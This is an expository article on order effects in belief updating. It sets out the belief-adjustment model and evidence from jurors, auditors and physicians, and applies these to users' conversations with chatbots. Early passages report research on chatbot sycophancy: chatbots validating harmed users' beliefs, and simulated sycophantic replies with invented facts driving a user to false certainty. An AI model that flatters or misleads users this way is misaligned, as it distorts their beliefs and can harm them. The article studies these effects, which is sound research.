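# Order effects in conversations between people and language models: what belief-updating research predicts and how to test it

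## What is an order effect in a conversation?

An order effect is a difference in someone's final judgement that comes only from the order in which they received the same material. Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have looked for such effects in jurors, physicians and other people who weigh evidence. People now also discuss business plans, symptoms and theories with chatbots, programs that use a language model to answer in ordinary prose, and some finish with a different opinion from the one they began with. Part of that change may come from the order in which things came up. The belief-adjustment model, a psychological theory that Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992, ought to be relevant here.

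Suppose a bicycle mechanic tells a chatbot that she wants to leave her job and run a repair van. The chatbot sends her five replies. Four are encouraging: the town's only repair shop has a three-week queue, offices might pay her to service bicycles in their car parks, she could sell those offices yearly contracts, and with enough contracts she could put a second van on the road. The other reply warns her that few people have bicycles repaired in winter, while the loan on the van is due every month. At the end, she estimates the chance that the business will make money. There is an order effect if her estimate depends on whether the warning came first or last.

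A warning could plausibly have more effect at the start or at the end. If it comes first, it might affect how she reads everything after it, or she might have half forgotten it by the fifth reply. If it comes last, it might make her drop the plan, or it might seem like a detail because she has already adopted the plan.

### The terms

A turn is one message in a conversation, from the user or from the model. Drift is the change in the user's belief, or in the model's stated position, between the start and the end of the conversation. Sequence-driven drift is the part of that change that depends on the order of the turns. The reply about winter is a caution, which is a reply that gives a reason to doubt the idea under discussion. If the mechanic agrees with each suggestion as it arrives, the replies about offices, contracts and a second van are incremental extensions, because each accepts her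 last statement and adds a claim that goes slightly further in the same direction.

Conversations like this can end far from where they began. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chats of 19 users who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed markers of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and validate their beliefs. One user kept reworking a text the chatbot had written and pasting it into new conversations, and the chatbot eventually described the result as a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding". Because these users were included for having reported harm, the 80% figure can't be used to estimate how common sycophancy is in ordinary chats.

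An order effect is called primacy when material influences the final judgement more if it comes early, and recency when it has more influence if it comes late. A 1998 experiment by Bergus and colleagues, described by Trueblood and Busemeyer (2012) in *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning*, found a recency effect. In it, 315 physicians estimated how likely it was that a patient had an infection. Their average first estimate was 0.67. Among physicians who then read the history and physical examination, the average rose to 0.78, then fell to 0.51 after they saw the laboratory results. Among those who saw the laboratory results first, it fell to 0.44 and then rose to 0.59. Both groups saw the same evidence, but their final estimates differed by eight percentage points. Each piece of evidence also changed the estimate more when it came second. The laboratory results lowered it by 27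 points instead of 23, and the history and physical examination raised it by 15 instead of 11.

An order effect can also depend on when the person is asked for a judgement. In step-by-step judgement, the person states or revises an opinion after each piece of evidence. In end-of-sequence judgement, the person gives one opinion after seeing all of it. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave mock jurors four items of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence. Jurors who rated the probability of guilt after every item ended at an average of 0.67 when the prosecution came last and 0.48 when the defence did. Jurors who gave a rating only after each whole set, which approximates end-of-sequence judgement, showed no reliable order effect. A chatbot user who isn't asked for a judgement may still be revising an opinion after each message, or may form one only at the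 end.

### What order should do to a belief

Is an order effect a mistake? Probability theory offers a benchmark, and it is easiest to see in odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Bayes' rule then reads:

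new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Say the mechanic starts at even odds and meets three pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 4, 1/2 and 3, where the 1/2 is the caution. Her final odds are 1 × 4 × 1/2 × 3 = 6, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 6/7, about 0.86. Multiplication gives the same product in any order. The route is another matter:

| Order of the evidence | After one item | After two | After three |
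|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 4, 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 4, 1/2, 3 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| 4, 3, 1/2 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

Even a perfect reasoner's belief trajectory, the series of ratings over the conversation, depends on order. If she stops after two replies, her final rating may be 0.67 or 0.92, because the order determines which evidence she has seen by then.

Jacobs (2025), in *Commutativity of probabilistic belief revision*, proves the general result that the order of updates does not matter. Each update multiplies the probability of each possibility by a weight for the evidence and then rescales the results to sum to one, so two updates multiply by the same two weights in either order. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, uses the odds form of Bayes' rule to show that grouping the evidence does not matter either. A Bayesian who updates after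 every signal ends with the same belief as one who waits and updates on all of them together, so step-by-step and end-of-sequence judgements should agree.

Fixed multipliers can be shuffled like this only if the strength of each item does not depend on what came before. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, states this condition for signals that are conditionally independent and identically distributed, which means that someone who already knew the truth could not use one signal to help predict the next. Much of what a chatbot writes breaks the condition. If two replies rely on the same market report, the second deserves a smaller multiplier than it would on its own. A careful Bayesian makes that reduction for whichever reply comes second and reaches the same final estimate in either order. Overlap therefore cannot justify the physicians' estimates, because the two groups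 ended with different averages. It might justify the difference in the multipliers those averages imply for the laboratory results, which changed the odds of infection by a factor of about 0.39 when they came first and 0.29 when they came last.

A person can update poorly without showing an order effect. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people judged the accuracy of a simulated AI system as they watched it succeed and fail, and they revised their beliefs at roughly half the Bayesian rate. Someone who under-reacts evenly to all evidence, for example by taking the square root of every likelihood ratio, arrives at odds of √6 in the mechanic's case whatever order the evidence comes in.

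Order enters once people also discount the belief they already hold. Benjamin writes the biased update like this:

new odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (old odds)^d

When d is below 1, each new item further shrinks the contribution of the earlier ones. After three items, the last has the exponent c and the first has only c × d². In Benjamin's averages across earlier experiments, c is 0.53 and d is 0.88. With those values, the mechanic ends at 0.72 if the caution comes first and at 0.67 if it comes last. This five-point gap is only a rough guide to the size of the effect, because the experiments used far simpler signals than chatbot replies.

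An order effect can also arise from the likelihood ratios. Qiao and Lagnado asked their jurors how probable each item would be if the defendant were guilty and if she were innocent, which gives a personal likelihood ratio for every item. In the step-by-step group, the average rating at each stage was close to what Bayes' rule gives from those ratios and the previous rating. The final ratings still differed by 19 points between the two orders. The jurors probably judged the same item stronger or weaker depending on its position, though small departures from the rule at each step may also have added up.

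### When order may rightly matter

In conversation, changing the order of the evidence often changes the evidence itself, contrary to the benchmark's assumption. Jacobs gives the example of "Alice is sick" and "Bob visits Alice". In that order, Bob seems kind. In reverse order, a reader may wonder whether Alice caught the illness from Bob. People interpret each sentence in light of the one before, and speakers usually tell events in the order they happened, so a listener who draws different conclusions from the two versions isn't making an error. In the mechanic's chat, a remark that the winter problem is "easy to fix" makes sense only if the winter problem has already come up.

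Early turns can also reveal how reliable the source is. If the chatbot begins by praising a plainly terrible name for the van, the mechanic has reason to discount the praise that follows. If the silly praise came last, an ideal reasoner would go back and discount the earlier replies too, reaching the same conclusion, but a person with an ordinary memory may not manage it. Timing can also be informative in itself, even for an ideal reasoner. A caution that the chatbot offers unprompted in its first reply is better evidence that it reports bad news than one it gives only after she asks what could go wrong.

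Listeners seem to treat an argument's position as a clue to its importance. Igou and Bless (2003), in *Inferring the importance of arguments*, proposed that people expect speakers to present arguments in a certain order, and that this expectation determines whether the first or the last argument weighs most. In a later experiment, *Conversational expectations as a basis for order effects in persuasion* (2007), they found an order effect when the expectation applied but no reliable effect when they had discredited it. How important people thought the arguments were accounted for the difference. Giving the last argument more weight makes sense when a human speaker saves the main point for last, but a chatbot may not follow that convention.

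The biggest difficulty is that the user's messages change what comes next. If the caution comes first, the mechanic may ask about winter work, and the next few replies will then be about winter. The two conversations now differ in content as well as order, so comparing their endings no longer isolates the effect of order.

A language model produces each reply by computing what is likely to come next, given the words of the conversation so far and their order. Putting the same turns in a different order changes the model's input, so its replies can depend on order, as the user's beliefs can. Researchers have begun to measure how much order affects the replies.

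For models, as for people, order ought to matter in some cases and not in others. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, call an ordering "task-preserving" if it leaves the relevant information unchanged. Any ordering of a list of coin tosses meets this definition. Reordering a set of examples does not if the first example has a special role, and a model that ignored position there would be making a mistake. Most conversations have some turns whose order carries relevant information and some whose order doesn't.

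### Separating order from the rest of drift

Order is only one of several causes of a user's drift. The table gives invented final beliefs, in percent, for three groups of users who all start at 50. The five-reply conversations contain one caution and the ten-reply conversations contain two, so the proportion of cautions is the same.

| Group | Replies | Caution first | Caution last | Average drift | Order effect |
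|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 70 | 64 | +17 | 6 |
| A | 10 | 82 | 76 | +29 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 80 | 80 | +30 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 55 | 45 | 0 | 10 |

In group A's short conversation with the caution first, total drift is 20 points. Moving the caution to the end would remove 6 of them, so 6 points are sequence-driven, at least compared with that one alternative order. Doubling the number of replies raises the average ending from 67 to 79, and those 12 points are the effect of more turns, which here also means more arguments. Group B drifts furthest of the short conversations, but none of that drift comes from order. In group C, the average user ends exactly where she began, but the position of one reply changes the result by 10 points.

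Group B resembles a simulation in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), in which a user starts at even odds on a question. Each round, she voices an opinion drawn from her current belief. A sycophantic reply then gives whichever fact, real or made up, best supports that opinion. She takes every reply as impartial and updates by Bayes' rule. When all replies were sycophantic, she reached 99% confidence in the false answer in about half of the 100-round conversations, compared with almost none when the chatbot was impartial.

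None of this enormous drift is an order effect. Each reply in the simulation multiplies her odds by 3/2 or 2/3, so her final belief depends only on how many replies of each kind she receives. A surplus of twelve misleading replies takes her past 99% regardless of when they occur, and shuffling a finished transcript would not change her final belief. Early replies do have extra influence in this model, because they affect the opinion she voices next and therefore the facts she gets back. But they do this by changing the content of the conversation, which the definition of an order effect holds fixed.

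Group B's equal endings don't rule out every order effect. Benjamin's review cites several experiments in which early signals counted for more than middle ones, and several others in which the latest signals did. If both happen at once, moving the caution from first to last may not change the ending, but moving it to the middle would. Benjamin points out that comparing two mirrored orders can show only which tendency is stronger.

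Averages can hide an order effect as well. Sarnoff had participants guess which of two decks of cards a computer was drawing from, and varied the position of a single conflicting card, much as one might move the caution. In the version with weaker evidence, the average belief after three cards was 9 points lower when the conflicting card came last than when it came first or second. Averaged over the three orders, belief was 0.58, close to the Bayesian value of 0.60. Only a quarter to a third of participants showed the effect, but a conflicting card at the end lowered their estimate by 25 to 57 points, often far enough that they favoured the wrong deck.

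## What does the belief-adjustment model say?

In the belief-adjustment model, a person moves their current opinion up or down as each new item of evidence arrives. The revised opinion is the starting point for the next item. How far an item moves the opinion depends on how high the opinion already is, and this dependence causes most of the model's order effects.

### Asch and Anderson

In *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946), the psychologist Solomon Asch read out a list of traits and asked listeners what they thought of the person who had them. One group heard "intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious" and another heard the same six words in reverse. The group that heard "intelligent" first formed the better impression, which is a primacy effect. Asch thought the first words changed the meaning of the later ones. For example, stubbornness might be seen as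 firmness in an intelligent person but as spite in an envious one.

From the 1960s, Norman Anderson developed an account in which the words keep their meaning and only their weight changes. Lopes (1981), in *Averaging Rules and Adjustment Processes*, writes this kind of model as a weighted average:

impression = w_0 × s_0 + w_1 × s_1 + … + w_n × s_n

Each s is the value of one item, each w is that item's weight, and the weights add up to one. The first term is the person's neutral impression before hearing anything. Primacy arises if later items have smaller weights, perhaps because listeners have stopped paying close attention, and recency arises if later items have larger weights.

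A person can also build up the average one item at a time, as Schlottmann (2018), in *How Children Form and Update Beliefs from an Evidence Series*, explains:

new impression = old impression + weight × (value of the new item − old impression)

In this version, one more pleasant detail about someone you already like changes your opinion little, because it is close to what you already think. An unpleasant detail is further from your opinion and changes it more. Lopes argued that people can behave like this without calculating an average, simply by moving their opinion part of the way toward each new item.

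Hogarth and Einhorn adopted this adjustment process in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). They added a second way of reading evidence and a rule for setting the weights, and specified when to expect primacy, recency or neither.

### The equation and its two ways of reading evidence

The core of the model is one line:

S_k = S_(k-1) + w_k[s(x_k) − R]

Suppose a woman is reading reviews of a new restaurant. S_(k-1) is how good she thinks the restaurant is before she reads review number k, on a scale from 0 to 1, and S_k is what she thinks afterwards. S_0 is her opinion before she reads any reviews. The review is x_k, and s(x_k) is the value she gives it, which may differ from the value another reader would give it. R is the reference point she compares that value with. The weight w_k, also between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the difference that she adds to her opinion.

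R depends on how she encodes the evidence. In evaluation mode, she asks whether the review counts for or against the restaurant and scores it from −1 to +1. R is 0, so even a mildly favourable review raises her opinion. In estimation mode, she asks how good the restaurant would be if she went by this review alone and scores it from 0 to 1. R is her current opinion, S_(k-1), which turns the equation into a running average like Anderson's. A review raises her opinion only if its score is higher than her current opinion.

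The same review can raise her opinion in one mode and lower it in the other. Suppose her opinion is 0.7 and the next review is mildly favourable. In evaluation mode the review might have a value of +0.2, so her opinion rises. In estimation mode it might have a value of 0.6, which is below 0.7, so her opinion falls. A completely neutral review has no effect in evaluation mode, but in estimation mode it moves her opinion toward the middle of the scale. Lopes cites experiments by James Shanteau and a colleague in which neutral information moved people's judgements toward neutral. Under Bayes' rule, neutral evidence leaves a belief unchanged because its likelihood ratio is 1.

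Lopes tested the same idea with weak evidence instead of neutral evidence. In one experiment, 39 students played a machinist diagnosing a faulty milling machine. One fault made about 75% of the parts too large, and the other made about 75% too small. The students saw a sample of ten parts, gave a rating, saw a second sample from the same machine and revised the rating. A sample of six large parts and four small ones is nine times as probable under the first fault as under the second, so it should always raise belief in the first. But a student who averages the samples will lower the rating if the first sample had nine large parts and one small one, because the second sample is weaker evidence. Students made errors of this kind, moving their ratings toward neutral when weaker evidence followed stronger evidence for the same fault.

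The students' first ratings were also close to the proportion of large parts in the sample, as if they had reported that proportion. This looks like estimation, even though the question was about which of two hypotheses was true. A researcher therefore can't be sure from the wording of a question how people encode the evidence.

### The contrast rule

Hogarth and Einhorn let the weight depend on the current belief:

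w_k = αS_(k-1) for negative evidence, where s(x_k) is at or below R

w_k = β(1 − S_(k-1)) for positive evidence, where s(x_k) is above R

The constants α and β, both between 0 and 1, measure how sensitive the person is to negative and positive evidence, respectively. Someone with a high α and a low β takes criticism seriously and is hard to impress.

Negative evidence has more impact on someone who starts with a higher opinion. *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment* (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993) calls this a "contrast or surprise effect". A bad review shocks someone who expected a wonderful restaurant more than someone who already had doubts. *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues) calls the starting opinion an anchor, so a larger anchor gives the same disconfirming item more impact. Positive evidence has the most impact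 on someone with a low opinion.

In evaluation mode, a negative item of strength n reduces the current belief by a fixed share, αn. A positive item of strength p reduces the remaining doubt, which is 1 minus the current belief, by a fixed share, βp.

*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* reports physicians' judgements that allow a rough check of the contrast rule. The laboratory results lowered the average estimate by nearly the same proportion in both groups, about 34% when they came first and 35% when they came second, as the rule requires. The rule fits the history and physical examination less well, because they closed 33% of the gap between the average estimate and certainty when they came first but 27% when they came second. Applying the percentages from the group that saw the history first to the other group gives a final estimate of 0.63. The actual figure was 0.59, so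 the rule predicts the right direction for the order effect but somewhat overestimates its size.

Bayes' rule also makes the effect of an item depend on the current belief, but in a different way. Suppose negative evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1/2, and α and n are such that the contrast rule removes a third of the belief. Someone at 0.5 falls to 0.33 under either rule. Someone at 0.9 falls to 0.82 under Bayes' rule, because high odds are still fairly high after being halved, but to 0.60 under the contrast rule. A Bayesian who is completely certain does not move, while the contrast rule produces its largest drop at that point.

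### Why the last item wins when evidence is mixed

Suppose the woman starts at 0.5 and reads one good review and one bad one, with values of +0.4 and −0.4. She encodes them in evaluation mode, and α and β are both 1.

| Order | Start | After the first review | After the second review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, then bad | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.70 | 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.42 |
| Bad, then good | 0.50 | 0.50 − 0.50 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.4 = 0.58 |

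If she reads the good review first, it raises her opinion to 0.70, and the bad review then lowers it by more than it would have from her starting point. If she reads the bad review first, her opinion falls, and the good review likewise has a larger effect. Her final opinion favors the review she read last, and the two orders leave her 0.16 apart.

The gap has a simple general formula. If the positive item, of strength p, comes first, her final belief is:

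(1 − αn)[S_0 + βp(1 − S_0)]

If the negative item, of strength n, comes first, it is:

(1 − αn)S_0 + βp[1 − (1 − αn)S_0]

When you multiply these out, both contain the term (1 − αn)(1 − βp)S_0. It cancels when you subtract the first expression from the second, which leaves:

βp − (1 − αn)βp = αβpn

With α = β = 1 and both strengths at 0.4, the difference is the 0.16 in the table. It doesn't depend on the starting belief. Depending on the order of the reviews, someone who begins at 0.1 ends at about 0.28 or 0.44, and someone who begins at 0.9 ends at about 0.56 or 0.72.

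Because the formula is a product, an order effect occurs only if every factor is nonzero. A person who ignores all criticism has an α of zero and shows no order effect, no matter how one-sided their opinion becomes. Stronger items produce a larger gap. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reported this pattern, with larger recency effects when the conflicting items were further apart in value.

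Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, summarise the prediction as the last item mainly determining the final judgement. This is true only when the evidence is very strong and people are very sensitive to it. When α, β, p and n are all 1, the last item alone determines the final judgement. With two items of strength 0.2, the final judgements from the two orders differ by at most 0.04, which a small experiment could easily miss.

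### Evidence that all points the same way

Now suppose both reviews are favourable. In evaluation mode, each removes a fixed share of the doubt that remains:

1 − S_k = (1 − S_(k-1)) × (1 − βs(x_k))

If all the reviews are favourable, the final doubt is the starting doubt multiplied by one factor per review, so the order of the reviews doesn't affect it. Order doesn't matter when all the reviews are unfavourable either, because each one multiplies the belief by one minus α times its strength. Ibrahim and Shehata list this absence of order effects among the model's predictions, as do Zhang and colleagues. It is one of the more useful predictions because many other explanations of recency don't share it. For example, if the woman had forgotten the earlier review, her final belief would depend on whether the stronger of two good reviews came first or last.

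Estimation mode doesn't share it either. The next table shows how a mild and a strong favourable review change belief in both modes, again starting from 0.5 with α = β = 1. The mild review has a value of +0.2 in evaluation mode and 0.6 in estimation mode, and the strong review has values of +0.8 and 0.9.

| Mode | Mild review first | Then strong | Strong review first | Then mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
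| Evaluation | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Estimation | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

In estimation mode, the mild review lowers her opinion if it comes second, for the same reason that the six large parts disappointed Lopes's students. This produces recency even though both reviews favour the restaurant. If the weight were a constant w instead of following the contrast rule, her final opinions in the two orders would differ by w² times the difference between the reviews' values, so any two reviews of unequal value would produce recency.

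*Causal Induction and the Revision of Belief* (Yarlett and Ramscar, 2003) uses a closely related rule that helps to explain why the modes differ. Supporting evidence moves a belief some fraction of the way toward 1, and conflicting evidence moves it some fraction of the way toward 0. In its simplest version, this is the same arithmetic as evaluation mode with the contrast rule. Two good reviews move the belief toward the same endpoint, so their order doesn't matter. A good and a bad review move it toward opposite endpoints, and the later one has more influence because nothing follows to weaken it. In estimation mode, every review moves the belief toward that review's own value, so even two good reviews can move it in opposite directions.

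The biased form of Bayes' rule in Benjamin's review, in which people discount the odds they already hold, also implies recency when all the evidence points the same way, because it discounts old evidence regardless of direction. An experimenter could therefore distinguish evaluation mode from both that rule and estimation mode by giving people supporting items of unequal strength. The items would need to differ in strength because swapping equally strong items changes nothing.

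All these calculations treat the value of an item as fixed and let only its weight vary with the person's current belief. Asch thought that the item's meaning changed, which in Hogarth and Einhorn's notation would be a change in s(x_k). Qiao and Lagnado's jurors probably judged some items stronger or weaker depending on where they appeared in the sequence. If so, both explanations could be right, and final judgements alone won't show how much each contributes.

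### One judgement at the end

So far the woman has revised her opinion after every review. She might instead read them all and then make up her mind. For this case, Hogarth and Einhorn replace the chain of adjustments with a single one:

S_k = S_0 + w_k[s(x_1, …, x_k) − R]

Here s(x_1, …, x_k) is one value for the whole set, such as a weighted average of the separate values. The adjustment starts from S_0, her opinion before any of the reviews. Because no earlier review has raised or lowered that opinion, the contrast that produced recency does not occur.

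If she gives the good and the bad review equal weight, they cancel out and she stays at 0.5. But suppose her attention wanders, so that the first review gets 60% of the weight and the second gets 40%. With the good review first, the combined value is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.4 = +0.08. The contrast rule gives a weight of 0.5, so she ends at 0.54, or at 0.46 if the bad review comes first. This is primacy, the opposite of what the same reviews produced when she revised her opinion after each one. It depends on how she combines the reviews, not on the equation alone.

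Whether someone updates along the way is separate from when a researcher asks for an answer. Schlottmann gives the example of drawing sweets from a bag. You might take out quite a few without forming any view of how many are lemon sherbets, until someone who loves them asks. When you meet someone new, though, it is hard not to form an impression, and you revise it automatically as you learn more. Schlottmann notes that Hogarth and Einhorn concluded that people often update as they go even when they only have to give a final answer. This is why the model's predictions also depend on how difficult the material is.

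### The table of predictions

The 1992 paper combines response mode with two features of the task. Complexity covers both how much information each item contains and how unfamiliar the task is. A single adjective is simple, while a page of argument about an unfamiliar subject is complex. As for length, Hogarth and Einhorn counted series of up to 12 items as short and series of 17 or more as long when they classified earlier experiments. Their predictions for mixed evidence are as follows:

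| Length | When the person gives a judgement | Simple items | Complex items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | After each item | Recency | Recency |
| Short | Once, at the end | Primacy | Recency |
| Long | After each item | Force toward primacy | Force toward primacy |
| Long | Once, at the end | Force toward primacy | Force toward primacy |

The recency effect in the first row comes from contrast. The person has to state an opinion after each item, so they judge the next item against an opinion that the previous one has just changed.

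The model predicts primacy for short, simple series with one final judgement. Six adjectives are easy to keep in mind and combine at the end, so the person never makes the separate adjustments that produce contrast. Only the decline in attention over the list remains, and it favours the early items.

Complex items produce recency effects even when the person answers only once, because few people can hold several pages of argument in memory and weigh them all together at the end. It is easier to keep one running opinion and revise it after each page, and someone who does this will show the same contrast effect as if a researcher had asked for a rating each time.

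People become less sensitive to new evidence as a long series goes on. They may be tired, and each new item is also a smaller part of everything they have seen. In the equations, α and β shrink as k grows, which gives early items an advantage. Hogarth and Einhorn call this a "force toward primacy" because contrast still pushes toward recency whenever the person updates step by step, and the model doesn't predict in general which effect will be stronger.

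Declining sensitivity can reverse or cancel the recency effect that contrast produces. Suppose the woman's sensitivity to the second review is half her sensitivity to the first. With the good review first, her belief rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.56. With the bad review first, it falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.44. The recency in the original example has become primacy. If her sensitivity instead falls by two-sevenths, or about 29%, she ends at exactly 0.50 in both orders. An experimenter would find no order effect, although contrast and declining sensitivity both affected her belief.

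When all the evidence points the same way, the model's predictions for short series change. In evaluation mode, it predicts no order effect instead of recency wherever the person updates step by step, including when complex items are followed by a single final judgement. Simple items judged at the end can still produce primacy if they differ in strength, because attention declines whichever way the evidence points.

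To use the table, a researcher has to decide which row and column a task belongs in, which can be difficult. *Adaptation to recent outcomes attenuates the lasting effect of initial experience* considers the model as an explanation for results from a task in which people repeatedly decided whether to keep inflating a balloon. Participants could have used evaluation, estimation or both. They made a decision at every pump, which suggests step-by-step processing, but they might also have relied on their overall experience with a series of pumps, or switched between the two. A researcher who classified the task after seeing the results could therefore make the model fit primacy, recency or no effect. The model's predictions can be properly tested only if the researcher decides on the encoding, the complexity and the likely process beforehand.

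## How well has the belief-adjustment model predicted people's judgements?

### Speaking last in court

In the UK, a defendant may make the final representations before the verdict. In US federal trials, the prosecution argues first, the defence answers, and the prosecution replies. If the belief-adjustment model is right, this difference could affect verdicts. For a short, complex series of evidence, such as a few conflicting items about an unfamiliar case, the model predicts recency whether jurors revise their opinion after each item or judge once at the end.

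Qiao and Lagnado tested both halves of this prediction with a murder case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose conviction for killing her two baby sons was quashed on appeal in 2003. Of the 159 mock jurors in Study 1, 81 gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after every item. The other 78 did so only twice, once after each side's set of four items.

The step-by-step group behaved as the model predicts. On average, they rated the probability of guilt 19 points higher when the prosecution came last, and their verdicts shifted the same way. The other group showed no reliable order effect on either measure, which contradicts the model. Even if these people treated each set as one large item, the first set would have raised or lowered their opinion before they judged the second, so contrast should still have favoured the side that spoke last.

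Study 2 combined the two procedures by having another 93 people judge the first set item by item and the second set as a whole. They ended at 61% with the prosecution last and 55% with the defence last, a difference that chance could easily produce. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that late evidence had extra influence in Study 1 because people processed it one step at a time, and not merely because it was late. They may be right, but with 93 people the result is compatible with anything from a primacy effect of about 4 points to a recency effect of about 15. A group that judged the first set as a whole and the second item by item would also help test this explanation.

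The story model, which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed to explain how jurors decide, may explain why order matters less when people judge evidence in bulk. According to the model, jurors assemble the evidence into a story about who did what and why, then judge how coherent it is. A late witness fills a gap in the story or makes it less believable, and it doesn't much matter which side's evidence came first. The order within the evidence can still matter. Pennington and Hastie found in 1992 that jurors' decisions depended on whether the evidence followed the order of the story or went issue by issue, because story order makes a story easier to build. Qiao and Lagnado kept the order within each set fixed, so they could not have detected such an effect.

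They also consider a more ordinary explanation, that the case was too easy. Hogarth and Einhorn expected people to keep a running opinion when there is too much evidence to hold in memory, and the experiment took only about nine minutes. But if the task was simple, the model predicts primacy for a single final judgement, and primacy didn't appear either. The model could still be right if some jurors showed primacy and others recency, and the two cancelled out in the average, but the results don't imply that this happened.

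The jurors' own estimates of the evidence suggest that a strong response to the side that spoke last cancelled an advantage for the side that spoke first. After the second set of evidence in Study 2, jurors who heard the defence last put the probability of guilt at 0.55. Applying Bayes' rule to their previous rating and their estimate of the strength of the defence evidence gave 0.70. Jurors who heard the prosecution last ended at 0.61, where the same calculation gave 0.49, though this second discrepancy was not statistically reliable. If both groups had followed their own estimates, the side that spoke first would have had an advantage of 21 percentage points. Instead, they moved further than that and finished in nearly the same place. Estimating the strength of four items at once is difficult, and Qiao and Lagnado suspect that the estimates were wrong. The story model offers another explanation,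 since people who are building a story may forget or play down whatever doesn't fit.

Earlier courtroom studies had mixed results. Qiao and Lagnado list three from the 1980s that found primacy and a larger number, beginning with Norman Anderson's in 1959, that found recency. In one of the recency studies, by Costabile and Klein in 2005, mock jurors gave more guilty verdicts when the critical incriminating evidence came from the last witness than when it came from the first. Those jurors made a single final judgement, and Qiao and Lagnado did not find recency in judgements of that kind.

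### Auditors and physicians

Much of the support for the model comes from accounting. Auditors have to judge whether claims in a company's books are true, such as that its customers will pay what they owe, using evidence that arrives over days or weeks. According to *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005), a literature review, the model has been integral to accounting research on how people revise beliefs.

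*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (Tubbs, Messier and Knechel, 1990) reports four experiments with 251 experienced auditors. Two other researchers had already found the predicted pattern in simplified problems, so Tubbs and colleagues used detailed audit scenarios.

| Experiment | Evidence | Step-by-step judgement | End-of-sequence judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All positive | No significant order effect | No significant order effect |
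| 2 | All negative | No significant order effect | No significant order effect |
| 3 | Mixed | Recency | No significant order effect |
| 4 | Mixed | Recency | Recency |

The model has a good record. It predicted no order effect when all the evidence points the same way, and recency when the evidence is mixed and people judge step by step. Both predictions held in both experiments that tested them. The results for end-of-sequence judgement are split, much as they are for jurors. In *Evidence order and belief revision in management accounting decisions*, business students also showed recency with mixed evidence, in both accounting and non-accounting cases.

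The first two experiments are weaker evidence than they look, because a non-significant difference may still be a small difference, and the items may have been too similar in strength for their order to matter under any theory. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* describes a more demanding test, in which each participant judged several combinations of evidence. The size of the recency effect depended mainly on how far apart the two items were in subjective value, and whether the items conflicted or agreed made no difference. Recency also persisted after training intended to help people understand the task and assess the evidence.

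This result is hard to explain by evaluation mode and looks much more like the averaging of estimation mode, although the experimenters had classed the tasks as evaluation tasks. If people were averaging, the model can account for the result, but only if the tasks are reclassified afterwards.

The same difficulty arises with complexity. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment* (1996), physicians read a case and estimated the probability of a brain tumour and of a transient ischaemic attack (a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain). They thought the ischaemic attack less likely when they learned of the patient's history of lung cancer at the end of the case rather than at the beginning. This recency effect appeared in both response modes and among both more and less experienced physicians.

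The study concluded that its end-of-sequence result contradicts the model, which it took to predict primacy there. But the model predicts primacy only when the items are simple. If a medical case counts as complex, the model predicts the recency that the study found, and Qiao and Lagnado read the model this way when they classify their legal case. Whether the result supports the model therefore depends on the distinction between simple and complex items, which Hogarth and Einhorn defined only loosely.

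### Evidence that people can explain away

In a series of experiments on air defence, the model failed in a way that relabelling can't fix. Patriot is an American missile system whose officers watch radar tracks and judge whether each aircraft is friendly or hostile. In *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, Adelman describes simulator research at Fort Bliss, Texas, in which experienced officers, alone and in teams of two, received the same information in different orders. The order changed their conclusions, but the effect was sometimes primacy, whereas the model predicts recency when people judge a few complex, conflicting items.

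Adelman's explanation is that the officers reinterpreted the information. They kept their first impression if they could explain away the latest item (primacy), and otherwise they went with the latest item (recency). For example, when an aircraft leaves the corridor reserved for friendly flights, an officer who already believes it is friendly because of its earlier behaviour may decide that the pilot is avoiding bad weather. An officer who sees it leave the corridor before forming that belief may take the departure as a sign of attack.

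This is close to Asch's idea of a change in meaning, which the model leaves out. The contrast rule predicts the opposite effect, because it gives unfavourable evidence the most weight when a belief is strong. But a strong belief also gives people the most reason to look for an innocent explanation. To predict which tendency will be stronger, a researcher would need to know whether a plausible explanation is available, and the model has no term for that.

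### Practice and confidence

Order effects might come from inexperience. In *Human Belief Revision and the Order Effect*, Wang, Zhang and Johnson (2000) gave 140 students a similar task, identifying aircraft as the commander of a naval ship. For each aircraft, the students learned whether it was on a commercial air route and whether it answered a warning. They rated the chance that it was friendly before seeing any evidence and again after each item. Between tests, they practised on four blocks of 36 aircraft and could find out what each one really was.

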